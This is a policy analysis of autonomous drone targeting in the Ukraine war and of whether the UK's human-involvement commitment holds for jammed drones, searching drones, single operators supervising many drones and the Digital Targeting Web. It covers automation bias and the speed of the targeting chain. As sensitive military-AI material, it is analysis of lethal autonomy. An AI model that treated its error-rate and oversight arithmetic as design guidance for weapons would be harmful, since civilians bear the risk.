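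An operator controlling a drone by cable can sometimes do a job that seems to require autonomy. In early 2026 the Institute for the Study of War described Russian "sleeper" drones, which lie beside a supply road and activate when a possible target comes near. Because these drones have a cable, an operator could watch the road and decide when to attack, which would not be possible with a mine.

Other methods strengthen the radio link. Ukrainian units have used signal amplifiers, remote antennas and relay drones, and some uncrewed ground vehicles connect through Starlink satellites. Starlink can lose its connection under trees, has a noticeable delay and makes an army dependent on one company. Starlink is still the main way Ukrainians control their drone boats, which operate over longer distances.

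The need for autonomy depends on the mission. At short range, an army with enough pilots can keep a person in control until impact and lose fairly little. It loses far more by doing so when the target is 200km away or flying towards a city at high speed. So jamming alone does not justify letting software choose targets. An army would also have to show that it could not do the job with fibre-optic cable, a better link or a target chosen by a person beforehand.

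### How much autonomy is really in use

Terminal guidance is now routine. Ukrainian forces first adopted it on a large scale for FPV drones in 2025, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). In 2026 they added it to "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that can attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukrainian industry makes tens of thousands of these a year.

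Ukraine also routinely uses decision-support systems. Its defence ministry has said that its systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

Software that chooses its own targets is still being tested. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, reports that until recently both armies used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen. Ukraine has accused Russia of testing drones that choose their own targets in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is conducting similar tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. By late August, nobody had reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

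The middle-strike drones may be closer to this boundary than the word "guidance" suggests. Axe writes that AI can steer a drone to its target after the operator loses contact. This is ordinary terminal guidance if the operator has already picked out a truck on the video. But if contact fails while the drone is still far from the road, the software would have to choose the truck, and Axe does not say whether any of the drones do that.

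The most extreme reported use dates from 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his team launched ten quadcopters that year in what he called "Terminator" mode towards Russian positions near Bakhmut. They had no video link, and the team had programmed them to attack anything they found in the area. Operators who later flew other drones over the site found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. The magazine published his account in June 2026, as recorded in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). UNITED24 Media called his statements the only evidence that such an attack has killed soldiers, and according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, his company has not repeated the trial. If his account is right, the technology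 for a crude free-ranging weapon existed in 2024.

Ukrainian rules may be one reason. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban. The ministry may have written the rule mainly for interceptors, or may allow exceptions for tests like those in Crimea.

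Some claims about autonomy describe plans. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a human only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Kostiuk and colleagues describe a race towards command centres that could assign targets to drones, ground robots and artillery within seconds. But the coordinated groups they describe from 2024 usually had three to eight drones. Kostiuk and colleagues consider small teams of people and machines more practical for now than autonomous swarms.

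### Are the sceptics right?

Two weeks after the British review was published, Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, argued that it "vastly overexaggerates" what AI and autonomy can do (*The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, reprinted by Caithness Business, 2025). He expected true autonomy to remain rare in combat, because even a swarm of drones needs people to program and operate it. He also thought the reviewers had overlooked the most obvious fact about the war, the number of soldiers it takes. By his figures, Ukraine had about 300,000 front-line troops and Russia about 400,000, each several times the size of the planned British Army.

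This was right as a description of the war in mid-2025. Kostiuk and colleagues, who covered 2022 to 2025, also found that AI mostly sped up analysis and guidance while people kept the decision to kill. But King was a little hard on the reviewers. In the passage he quotes, they attribute military power to networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces, not to autonomy alone.

King's point about numbers can also support the opposite conclusion, since a shortage of soldiers is a reason to build more autonomous machines. He would reply that such machines do not exist yet and that demand alone will not produce them.

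Axe's article begins with Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian FPV team between late 2024 and early 2025 and left disillusioned, partly because jamming was so effective. Axe thinks Jajcay was right at the time, but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem. This answers Jajcay well but does not refute King's scepticism, because King does not count a drone that homes in on a target chosen by its pilot as truly autonomous.

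A better test of King's forecast is the attack of 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes it as reportedly the first documented case of civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with "no human involvement". *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the narrower phrase "without a human in the loop".

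The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and its software chose what to hit there. The system had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. People had therefore chosen the place and, through the training, the type of object. British policy allows operational parameters of this kind. A decision to attack a petrol station in a city would still have to satisfy the law of armed conflict, whether a person or software chose the tank.

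The drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached the tanks. As far as anyone has reported, the software did not mistake a person for a target. A pilot might have avoided the building or noticed people nearby and turned away, but pilots crash too, and Russian pilots have deliberately attacked civilian sites. The deaths are evidence that a machine with nobody watching can fail among civilians, but they are not enough to judge how often it would fail compared with a piloted drone.

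The evidence that the drone was autonomous is good but not conclusive. It had no antenna for an operator's signals, and it was flying with about five others, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the drones. One, which the Russians had not encrypted, held terrain images for navigation and code listing the objects to attack. The missing antenna is weak evidence on its own, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need one either. The code suggests that the drone could choose its target, but the public account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

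Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, used the phrase "first documented" for civilian deaths from Russian drones with an autonomous system. Investigators may have missed earlier cases, because they can establish autonomy only if enough of the electronics survives.

King's claim that autonomy is rare still holds, since a few months of trials do not amount to widespread use, but his prediction that it will stay rare now looks doubtful. The computer in the Russian drone costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers. The main obstacles to wider use are reliability and each army's willingness to accept mistakes, and a country fighting for survival may accept many.

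### How the lessons reach Britain

Britain learns from the war through long contact with Ukraine's forces as well as through studies like the 2025 review. Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary in Andy Burnham's new government, says the relationship ranges from equipment and training to jointly developing technology. This joint development increasingly involves AI.

On 24 August 2026, Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would be the first foreign partner to use Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training AI on battlefield data. The data come from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

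The first projects are modest. One uses buried fibre-optic cable as a sensor to detect intruders at a British defence site, and draws on Ukrainian data. In another, the two countries will explore low-power AI chips for future drones and robots. These chips would let a small drone run better recognition software without draining its battery, which could help with both terminal guidance and autonomous targeting.

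A month later, the Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a collection of more than five million human-labelled battlefield frames, mostly from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Companies can train their models inside a secure system but cannot download the images. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of data to protect its troops.

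Data like these are hard to get any other way. Software trained on clean pictures of tanks may fail to recognise a muddy, half-hidden vehicle in a blurred video. But the published lists of what the images contain, which are incomplete, mention tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, and no civilians or civilian vehicles. Software that recognises Russian armour in a Ukrainian field may perform badly in a town elsewhere. Because the images include infantry, British companies can also use them to train software to recognise people as targets.

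In the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), the two leaders promise to lead in the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive" use of military AI. They plan joint assurance, which means checking together that systems behave as they should, and "proportionate governance". The declaration does not mention human involvement or control, and it creates no legal obligations. Britain's own policy still applies, but the declaration gives British companies no indication of how Ukrainian practice and British rules should fit together.

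The September invitation makes the omission more important. The ministry particularly wants technology that works fully when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable, and dpa-AFX's *British Companies To Access Key Ukraine Data To Develop AI Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that the models are for advanced drone swarms. A company could meet that request with a drone that finishes an attack on a target a person has chosen, or one that finds its own target after losing contact, and the same recognition software, trained on the same images, would work in either.

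## Does the promise still hold when a drone is jammed or one person runs many?

In 2022 the Ministry of Defence gave real-time human supervision of a weapon and operational parameters set by people as two examples of context-appropriate human involvement. Jamming can end the supervision partway through an attack, and running many drones can leave a supervisor too little time to judge what any of them is doing. The three cases below test how far the British wording applies under these conditions. Their numbers are illustrative and do not describe any British weapon.

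| | The jammed drone | The searching drone | The 20 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A pilot locks a drone on to a vehicle 1km away. The link fails, and the drone flies on at 25 metres a second for 40 seconds | A commander releases a drone to search an area for 30 minutes, out of contact, and attack any vehicle of a listed type | One person supervises 20 drones. Each proposes one attack a minute, which leaves three seconds for each proposal |
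| Who identifies the target | The pilot | Software | Software |
| Who selects it | The pilot | Software, from a type the commander listed | Software proposes and the supervisor approves |
| Who carries out the attack | Software, on the pilot's decision | Software | A drone, once the supervisor approves |
| What the person knows | The video up to the moment the link fails | Reports and forecasts from before the launch | Whatever the screen shows in three seconds |
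| What can change before impact | Anything near the vehicle, for 40 seconds | Anything in the area, for up to 30 minutes | Little if the drone is close to the target, more if it is far away |
| Form of involvement | Live supervision, then limits in the software | Limits set beforehand | Live approval |

### Forty seconds without a pilot

The 2022 commitment covers weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". The pilot of the jammed drone identified and selected the vehicle, and the software only had to follow it. Read literally, the commitment does not apply to this drone. Even if the software counts as identifying the vehicle again in every video frame, the drone would probably comply, because a person was watching until the link failed and the stored image of a single vehicle is a very narrow limit on what it can attack. In open country, the wording clearly permits this attack.

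The pilot is in much the same position as a gunner, whose shell can also spend 40 seconds in the air and cannot be called back. But a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, while the drone follows its target. If the target vehicle is parked, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second could cover 56 metres and be standing beside the vehicle when the drone arrives. If the vehicle is driving directly away at 50km/h, the drone gains only about 11 metres on it each second, so the chase lasts 90 seconds. It ends 1.25km from where the pilot last saw the vehicle, perhaps in a village, and the pilot would have weighed the danger to civilians in the wrong place.

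A 40-second limit on flying without a link would prevent that chase. Locking on later would also help, since a drone 300m from a parked vehicle needs only 12 seconds to reach it. But jamming is strongest near the target, so a pilot who waits may lose the link before locking on. Once the link has failed, the pilot cannot notice that the target is not military or call off the attack, so the pilot has to take precautions earlier, in choosing when and where to lock on.

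The wording becomes unclear if the vehicle disappears behind trees. If two similar trucks come out and the software follows the one that better matches its stored image, the software has selected a target without the pilot choosing between them. A designer can avoid the problem by making the drone abort when the match is poor or there is more than one candidate. Boardman and McNeish list such abort criteria among the ways people can control a system they are not watching.

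The commitment would forbid a drone that, after losing its target, could attack any other vehicle it came across, anywhere and at any time, because nobody would have supervised that second attack or set limits on it.

### Half an hour out of contact

The searching drone identifies, selects and attacks on its own, so the commitment applies to it in full. The commander has limited the area, the time and the type of target, which are the three kinds of limit that JSP 936 mentions. The UK Ministry of Defence also wrote in 2022 that "satisfactory and rigorous human control" does not always require real-time supervision. The wording therefore permits this form of human involvement.

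The ministry's 2022 warning about weapons without appropriate human involvement concerned systems that decide and act "within defined parameters". So a weapon can have parameters and still fail the standard if they do not suit the setting.

Even with the same software and the same limits set by the commander, a drone's risk of hitting the wrong vehicle can depend heavily on how many other vehicles are in the area. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software recognises 90% of the vehicles on its list and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for them. In an area with 10 listed vehicles and 20 others, it would on average flag nine correctly and 0.4 wrongly, so about 4% of the flagged vehicles would be mistakes. With 200 others instead of 20, it would flag four wrongly, and the share of mistakes would rise to about 31%. If the drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, those percentages are also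 its risk of hitting the wrong one.

Correctly identifying a target does not by itself make an attack lawful. A vehicle on the target list might be carrying wounded soldiers, its crew might be surrendering, or it might be parked outside a school. The risk to civilians also depends on which vehicles are listed, since few civilians drive tanks but both soldiers and farmers drive pickup trucks.

The wording fairly clearly permits the searching drone in a closed military area if tanks are on its target list, the person launching it has recent knowledge of the traffic, and the software has been tested in similar terrain. It is unclear about farmland with a few civilian roads. JSP 936 helps a little there, because in it the UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to define and demonstrate how a system responds to reasonably foreseeable inputs outside its design, such as a combine harvester. The commitment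 should forbid the same drone over a town with pickup trucks on the list. It should also forbid a launch without recent information about who is in the area, because the person launching the drone would have no basis for judging whether the limits were appropriate.

### Are limits set in advance a form of control?

The first argument for setting limits in advance is that they can rest on better judgement than live supervision. An officer planning a search can spend an hour studying maps and recent reports and consulting a lawyer, while a person supervising it live may have a few seconds and a blurred picture. The supervisor may also not understand why the system behaves as it does, which is why one researcher whom Boardman and McNeish cite thinks control over a system's design is more stringent than control during its use.

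Limits also reduce risk in a way that staff can calculate. The UK Ministry of Defence gives this as a reason for them in JSP 936, which says that bounds on a system's behaviour make its risks easier to quantify. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives is 22% during a 30-minute search and 4% during a five-minute search. A commander can therefore reduce the danger to civilians by shortening the search, even without seeing any of the targets.

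Critics object that someone who sets limits judges a class of attacks and never considers the particular one. A commander might approve attacks on tanks in a certain valley one afternoon without ever deciding to attack a particular tank while a family is walking past it. The proportionality test weighs military value against likely civilian harm, and both can differ from one tank to the next. In its 2022 ethical principles, the ministry itself calls the ability "to exercise human judgement over their outcomes" essential for AI systems. It is hard to see how a commander who has chosen only the type of vehicle exercises that judgement.

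One reply is to treat the whole search as a single attack and weigh the harm it might cause against the military advantage it might bring. Commanders already do something similar when they shell a wood without seeing each soldier in it. This works well in a small, uniform area, but in a large and varied one, a single overall judgement hides the places where the harm would outweigh the advantage. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds the UK, also restricts the approach where civilians are concentrated, by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target.

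Another fair reply is that a live pilot may judge no better. Any test of a searching drone should therefore compare it with real pilots using real video, not with a perfect observer. But a pilot who sees a white sheet hanging from a window can react even if nobody mentioned white sheets in training, while a drone with fixed rules can hold fire only for things its designers designed it to detect.

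Designers could teach it more of these, for example by making it abort if it detects people on foot or a bus near the target. That would be an improvement, but the software would then be making the judgement about the particular attack. It would also need to recognise civilians reliably, and the published descriptions of Ukraine's training images do not mention civilians.

The most careful British account of the conditions for control in advance comes from Boardman and McNeish, though it is research rather than policy. They say that prior human control is meaningful only if the people relying on it allow for moral, ethical and legal contingencies. They also reproduce sample requirements drafted by a NATO research group, one of which would require designers to give users enough information to understand "the likely future situation" in which the system will act without supervision. For the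 searching drone, that means a forecast of who will be in the area for the next half hour. The group did not specify how accurate the forecast must be, but wrote "[sufficiently accurate]" in square brackets for each project to replace with a number.

Limits give a commander real control when the commander can foresee what the weapon will meet. A practical test is whether the commander could, at launch, describe each kind of attack the drone might carry out and approve them all. A commander who can do this has judged the attacks in advance. Nobody could do it for the area with 200 other vehicles. A drone out of contact cannot receive new limits, so it should stop searching before the commander's forecast goes out of date.

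### Three seconds for each attack

The supervisor of the 20 drones may have less influence over who dies than the commander of the searching drone, even though the supervisor approves every attack. This arrangement keeps a person in the loop, and many people would consider it the strictest of the three. It also matches the ministry's first example, "some form of real-time human supervision".

If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to assess a proposal properly, they can handle two a minute, while 20 arrive. After ten minutes, 180 proposals are waiting. The supervisor can approve them without looking, let them lapse or slow the drones down. Giving each proposal 30 seconds would require ten supervisors, or drones that each proposed an attack only once every ten minutes. A limit on drones per supervisor would therefore not address the main problem, which is how many decisions arrive each minute.

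*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a command post where software keeps reassigning tasks. The system's output determines how many items each officer must monitor, whatever the number of staff, so officers have the least time to step in when the fighting is most intense. Officers approve more proposals when the system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes a habit, so an approval rate of 99% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. The paper recommends recording when operators reject a proposal and why.

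JSP 936 requires staff to analyse how they divide tasks between people and AI to ensure there is no "accountability gap". Formally, the supervisor closes that gap, because every strike has a named person responsible for it. Boardman and McNeish mention the risk that the supervisor could become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

The choices on the screen also matter. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw drones and tried to prevent crashes, the number of available actions affected how morally responsible participants thought the overseer was. It also affected how often they chose well, but the only significant difference was between having one action and having several. Preventing a crash is simpler than deciding on an attack. Still, a supervisor who can in practice only approve has little role, and "wait"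 and "look again" buttons would be of little use with three seconds for each decision.

### How many drones can one person watch?

Armed forces and companies have reasons to want each operator to control more aircraft, including lower training and staffing costs (Porat et al., 2016, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*). Researchers' estimates of how many machines one person can handle range from four aircraft to a hundred robots.

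The figure of four comes from tests at NASA's Langley Research Center. According to Aerospace America, a consultant who attended the researchers' presentation said they had firmly indicated that more than four aircraft would be problematic. One of the researchers was more cautious, saying the limit depends on what the operator is asked to do.

The figure of a hundred comes from a field exercise for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at a US Army training site in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Two trained commanders worked in shifts, using a virtual-reality headset to direct a mixed swarm of small aircraft and ground vehicles. They gave orders such as "survey this building", and the system could choose which robots to send. An algorithm estimated the commanders'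 workload from measurements such as speech and physical activity, and 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates indicated overload.

This is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, at least if the person is as well trained as these two. It does not show that one person can judge that many targets, because the exercise used printed tags, similar to QR codes, to represent enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table. The supervisor of the 20 drones has to identify targets without such tags.

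Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested simple attention in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number rose by eight and improved when it dropped by eight. After small reductions, people still reported a higher workload than usual for that number of drones, as though the earlier strain had not worn off.

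The participants had no military training and did not choose targets, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could detect most missing drones. They also think one universal limit on swarm size is impractical, because the number a person can manage varies widely with the task. That supports the British government's refusal to set a single figure. But the finding about sudden jumps suggests that a commander would be taking a risk by giving a tired supervisor eight more drones because a colleague has been hurt.

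### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A supervisor is useful only if they reject bad proposals. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and estimates of its strength vary widely between experiments.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people often changed their minds about a target when a robot disagreed with them. In their first experiment, 135 people on a simulated drone mission saw eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had been. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, which was random, and the participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer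 58% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The task made people unusually easy to sway because they were relying on a fading memory, could not check it and did not know that the robot was guessing. Deferring to a partner who may have a better memory is not foolish. Those who changed their answers had also been less sure of them initially. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model how armed forces identify targets.

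*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a much weaker effect among future officers. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

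Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, their estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, and changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been tested extensively. But both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials. The researchers could not tell whether these people distrusted the AI or were confident in their first answer, so some of the cadets' resistance to bad advice may have been a reluctance to change their minds at all.

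Training helps but may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even in their normal work and away from combat, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestions were wrong, and the least experienced group's fell from 80% to 20%.

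That result is worse than most results for experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Several of the other studies that found bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to rush. A drone supervisor has a great deal at stake but may have only three seconds for each decision.

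No experiment described here reproduces the supervisor's job, so any estimate of the errors is very rough. Suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong, or one a minute. If the supervisor accepted wrong proposals as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, about five wrong attacks an hour would get through. If the supervisor gave way as often as people did to Holbrook's robot, it would be 35. The true number could be higher than five, because the cadets had at least seven seconds for each aircraft and gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while the supervisor sees the software's answer first.

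A better display could help a little. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles used automated advice more accurately when the system was more transparent. Showing them how confident the system was made no difference, although the researchers think it might if people had other tasks at the same time. Under JSP 936, staff should identify other sources of information when an AI system advises an operator. Both remedies take time that this supervisor does not have.

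The wording most clearly permits the 20 drones to attack other drones over the sea, where three seconds for each attack may be plenty. Whether it permits attacks on armoured vehicles in open country is less clear, and depends on how often the software is wrong and how often supervisors catch its mistakes. Over a town, three seconds should fail the standard, because a supervisor who cannot look properly at a target does not have meaningful human control.

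Manufacturers have a different solution to the overload. *Stop operating drones start commanding swarms*, from the British arms company BAE Systems, describes a system in which one operator sets an objective and the swarm works out how to achieve it, so the operator no longer has to approve 20 proposals a minute. But if the objective includes attacking targets and nobody approves each attack, all 20 become searching drones, and control again depends on the limits. Limits adequate for one drone may not be adequate for 20. If each drone has a 4% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, and their errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one will do so.

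## Does the Digital Targeting Web leave people time to judge a target?

The Digital Targeting Web is a planned set of digital services that will link the British forces' sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The Ministry of Defence wants it to help commanders find and strike more targets in less time. Officers in a headquarters could then have too little time to judge each target, like the supervisor of 20 drones who had three seconds for each attack, even if the software only recommends targets.

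### From sensor to strike

POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, gives two examples of how the defence review's "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" would work together. In the first, a Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Digital systems automatically send data on the rest to a nearby headquarters. Human "deciders" there confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot the drones down, while troops at the base follow the same information and prepare their air defences.

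People have a clear role in this example, but its targets are drones, which are the easy case. POST's second example is closer to a hard case. A radar detects a suspected enemy tank, the system alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, and the drone confirms the tank's position. The system then matches the tank to the best weapon within reach. POST does not mention who approves the strike, probably for brevity, since it calls the web a decision-support system for human operators.

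A faster network can give people more time to think. Suppose the drones in the first example will reach the island in ten minutes. If officers spend six of those minutes passing on positions by radio and retyping them, they have four left to decide. If software does that work in one minute, they have nine. But they could also still decide in four minutes and spend the other five on a second target. Whether the web improves human judgement depends largely on how the forces use the time it saves.

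The software will also support targeting decisions. Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the 2025 defence review, described the web to MPs in July 2026. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reproduces his evidence, in which he said that AI would manage a database fed by satellites, aircraft, phones and much else, "supervised by clever people". He said this would support decisions that include "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". A commander who works down a ranked list has already let the software influence which targets get attention.

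The government promised a basic working version of the web in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. In 2025 it announced £1bn for the work, and the 2026 investment plan provides £1.8bn. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November 2026, Noah Sylvia found strong foundations but gaps in putting the plans into practice. POST warns that delays to the Digital Backbone, the ministry's programme for shared data and networks, are another obstacle.

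The Army's contribution is Project ASGARD, which is meant to help soldiers find and attack targets much further away. Soldiers tried a prototype in 2025 during Hedgehog, a NATO exercise in Estonia. That July, the ministry invited companies to develop AI for the "Decide" element of finding targets, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, and 26 companies won places. Computer Weekly reported in January 2026 that their contracts run for four years. The Royal Navy and the RAF have their own projects that will feed into the web, but ASGARD shows most clearly that the ministry wants AI to help decide on targets as well as find them.

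### Does a promise about weapons cover software?

The 2022 commitment is about weapons, so it appears not to cover ASGARD's decision software, which only recommends targets. But Computer Weekly quoted the commitment in its report on the ASGARD contracts, and a reader could easily take it as an assurance about the software.

JSP 936 and the law of armed conflict still apply, so the gap is in what Britain has publicly promised. That gap matters most if the software leaves little for a person to do before the weapon is fired.

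RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 study by Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill, describes how that could happen. A drone investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. Tollast and colleagues say no human would then be involved in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. That slightly overstates the case if soldiers still fire the gun, but they would not have judged the target. If the gun is automated as well, the satellite, drone and gun together identify, select and attack the target, although none does all three alone.

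The British commitment should sensibly be read as covering software and a gun together whenever nobody makes a decision between the two. Otherwise the ministry could avoid it by keeping them as separate systems. If an officer does make a decision, however briefly, the ministry can say that the software is only decision support or that a person was involved. The commitment doesn't specify how much time or information the officer's decision requires.

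The law partly answers this question by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A commander may have only a minute to check a target because an enemy rocket launcher is about to fire. But if the commander has only a minute because 40 other targets are waiting, their own side has caused the hurry by designing a process that produces targets faster than people can check them, and it would be hard to argue that a longer check was not feasible.

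### What the ministry has told industry

In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, the UK Ministry of Defence explains to companies what the web needs. The ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise listed the principles behind the web in slides it showed at an industry day in March 2026. The table compares the statements about people and safeguards in both documents with the 2022 policy.

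| Text | Wording | What a person would apparently do |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 policy | "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets" | Supervise the weapon or set its limits |
| Challenge Book, guiding principles | "Assume automation; prove trust" | Make sure that automated processes deserve trust |
| Challenge Book, decision support | "Humans need to remain in the loop" | Approve each attack |
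| Industry-day slides, as RUSI quotes them | "automation by default, human by exception" | Step in when a case is unusual |
| Industry-day slides, as RUSI quotes them | Assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it" | Carry out checks without slowing anything down |

The two statements in the Challenge Book are compatible if the automation applies to the work that supports a decision. In one of the ministry's examples, an analyst tracks a terrorist group's fuel convoy, and software lines up satellite images with data from sensors on the ground. This saves the analyst a lot of manual work without removing any judgement, and may leave more time to find out who is driving the trucks. Under "prove trust", the ministry also asks for systems that can explain their outputs and for "immutable audit trails", which are records nobody can alter.

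The sentence about the loop is badly worded. It says that humans must stay in the loop "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which literally means that people assist while something else decides. The intended meaning is almost certainly that AI should assist, because in the accompanying example AI recommends targets and human operators "validate AI outputs". Still, companies will design software from this document, so the sentence that protects the human role should describe that role correctly. Validating is also a smaller task than deciding, since the person starts from a proposal and looks for a reason to reject it.

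Elsewhere in the book, the ministry says a system "must automatically identify targets" and present them to users automatically. It does not ask for evidence against striking a target, such as a recent image of children in the yard, to be shown as prominently. It does ask for source information to be traceable, so a user with enough time could look for such evidence. The book mentions rules of engagement and the legal framework for targeting, but not civilians.

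#### Automation or autonomy?

RUSI quotes the first slogan on the slides as "automation by default", but press accounts give it as "autonomous by default". An automated system carries out steps that someone has specified, such as forwarding every radar detection to headquarters and comparing it with a list of protected sites. An autonomous system chooses its own steps towards a goal. It might send a drone to look at the detection, identify it as a tank and assign a gun to it. The press version would therefore depart much further from a rule that keeps people in the loop.

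RUSI's version is probably right, because its footnotes give the slides' title, the organisation that produced them and the month, and its wording is close to "Assume automation" in the Challenge Book. However, the footnotes do not link to the slides, so readers cannot see the slogan in context. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also reported on the slides in November 2026.

"Human by exception" is the more troubling half under either version. In an office, it would mean that software pays routine invoices and sends unusual ones to a manager. The slogan is harmless if the ministry means data handling. But if it means strikes, a tank in an open field could be attacked without human approval, while the decision to attack one beside a hospital would go to an officer. That would contradict the Challenge Book's requirement for a person in the loop. It might still comply with the 2022 policy,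 which allows people to exercise control by setting limits beforehand, but the software would have to recognise the exceptions reliably.

#### Can safeguards make targeting faster?

According to Tollast and colleagues, the principle that law and ethics must accelerate tempo "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". They argue that a legal review or security check is an extra step, so it adds time even if software does it. UK Defence Journal opened its report on the study with this criticism.

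Software could also speed up the safeguards themselves. Suppose an officer now spends an hour searching several databases for schools and hospitals near a target, and software can do it in ten seconds. The check would be faster and might be more thorough. Soldiers may also act sooner on a recommendation if they know that someone has tested the system properly. In this sense, good assurance can make targeting faster than it is today, though not faster than it would be with no checks at all.

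The principle fails when a check finds that a target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, because the law then has to constrain tempo. A company that followed the slide literally could treat every delay as a fault to remove, including delays that prevent unlawful attacks.

### What RUSI found among those who will use it

The August study draws on interviews and conversations with officials, service members, industry leads and other experts, and on official documents and research on recent wars. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales funded it, though RUSI says it remained independent. All four companies sell technology to armed forces and could gain from spending on the web, which makes the study's warnings about speed a little more persuasive. RUSI's wider programme on the web also aims to help the ministry set "measurable and achievable targets", so RUSI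 is not trying to stop the project.

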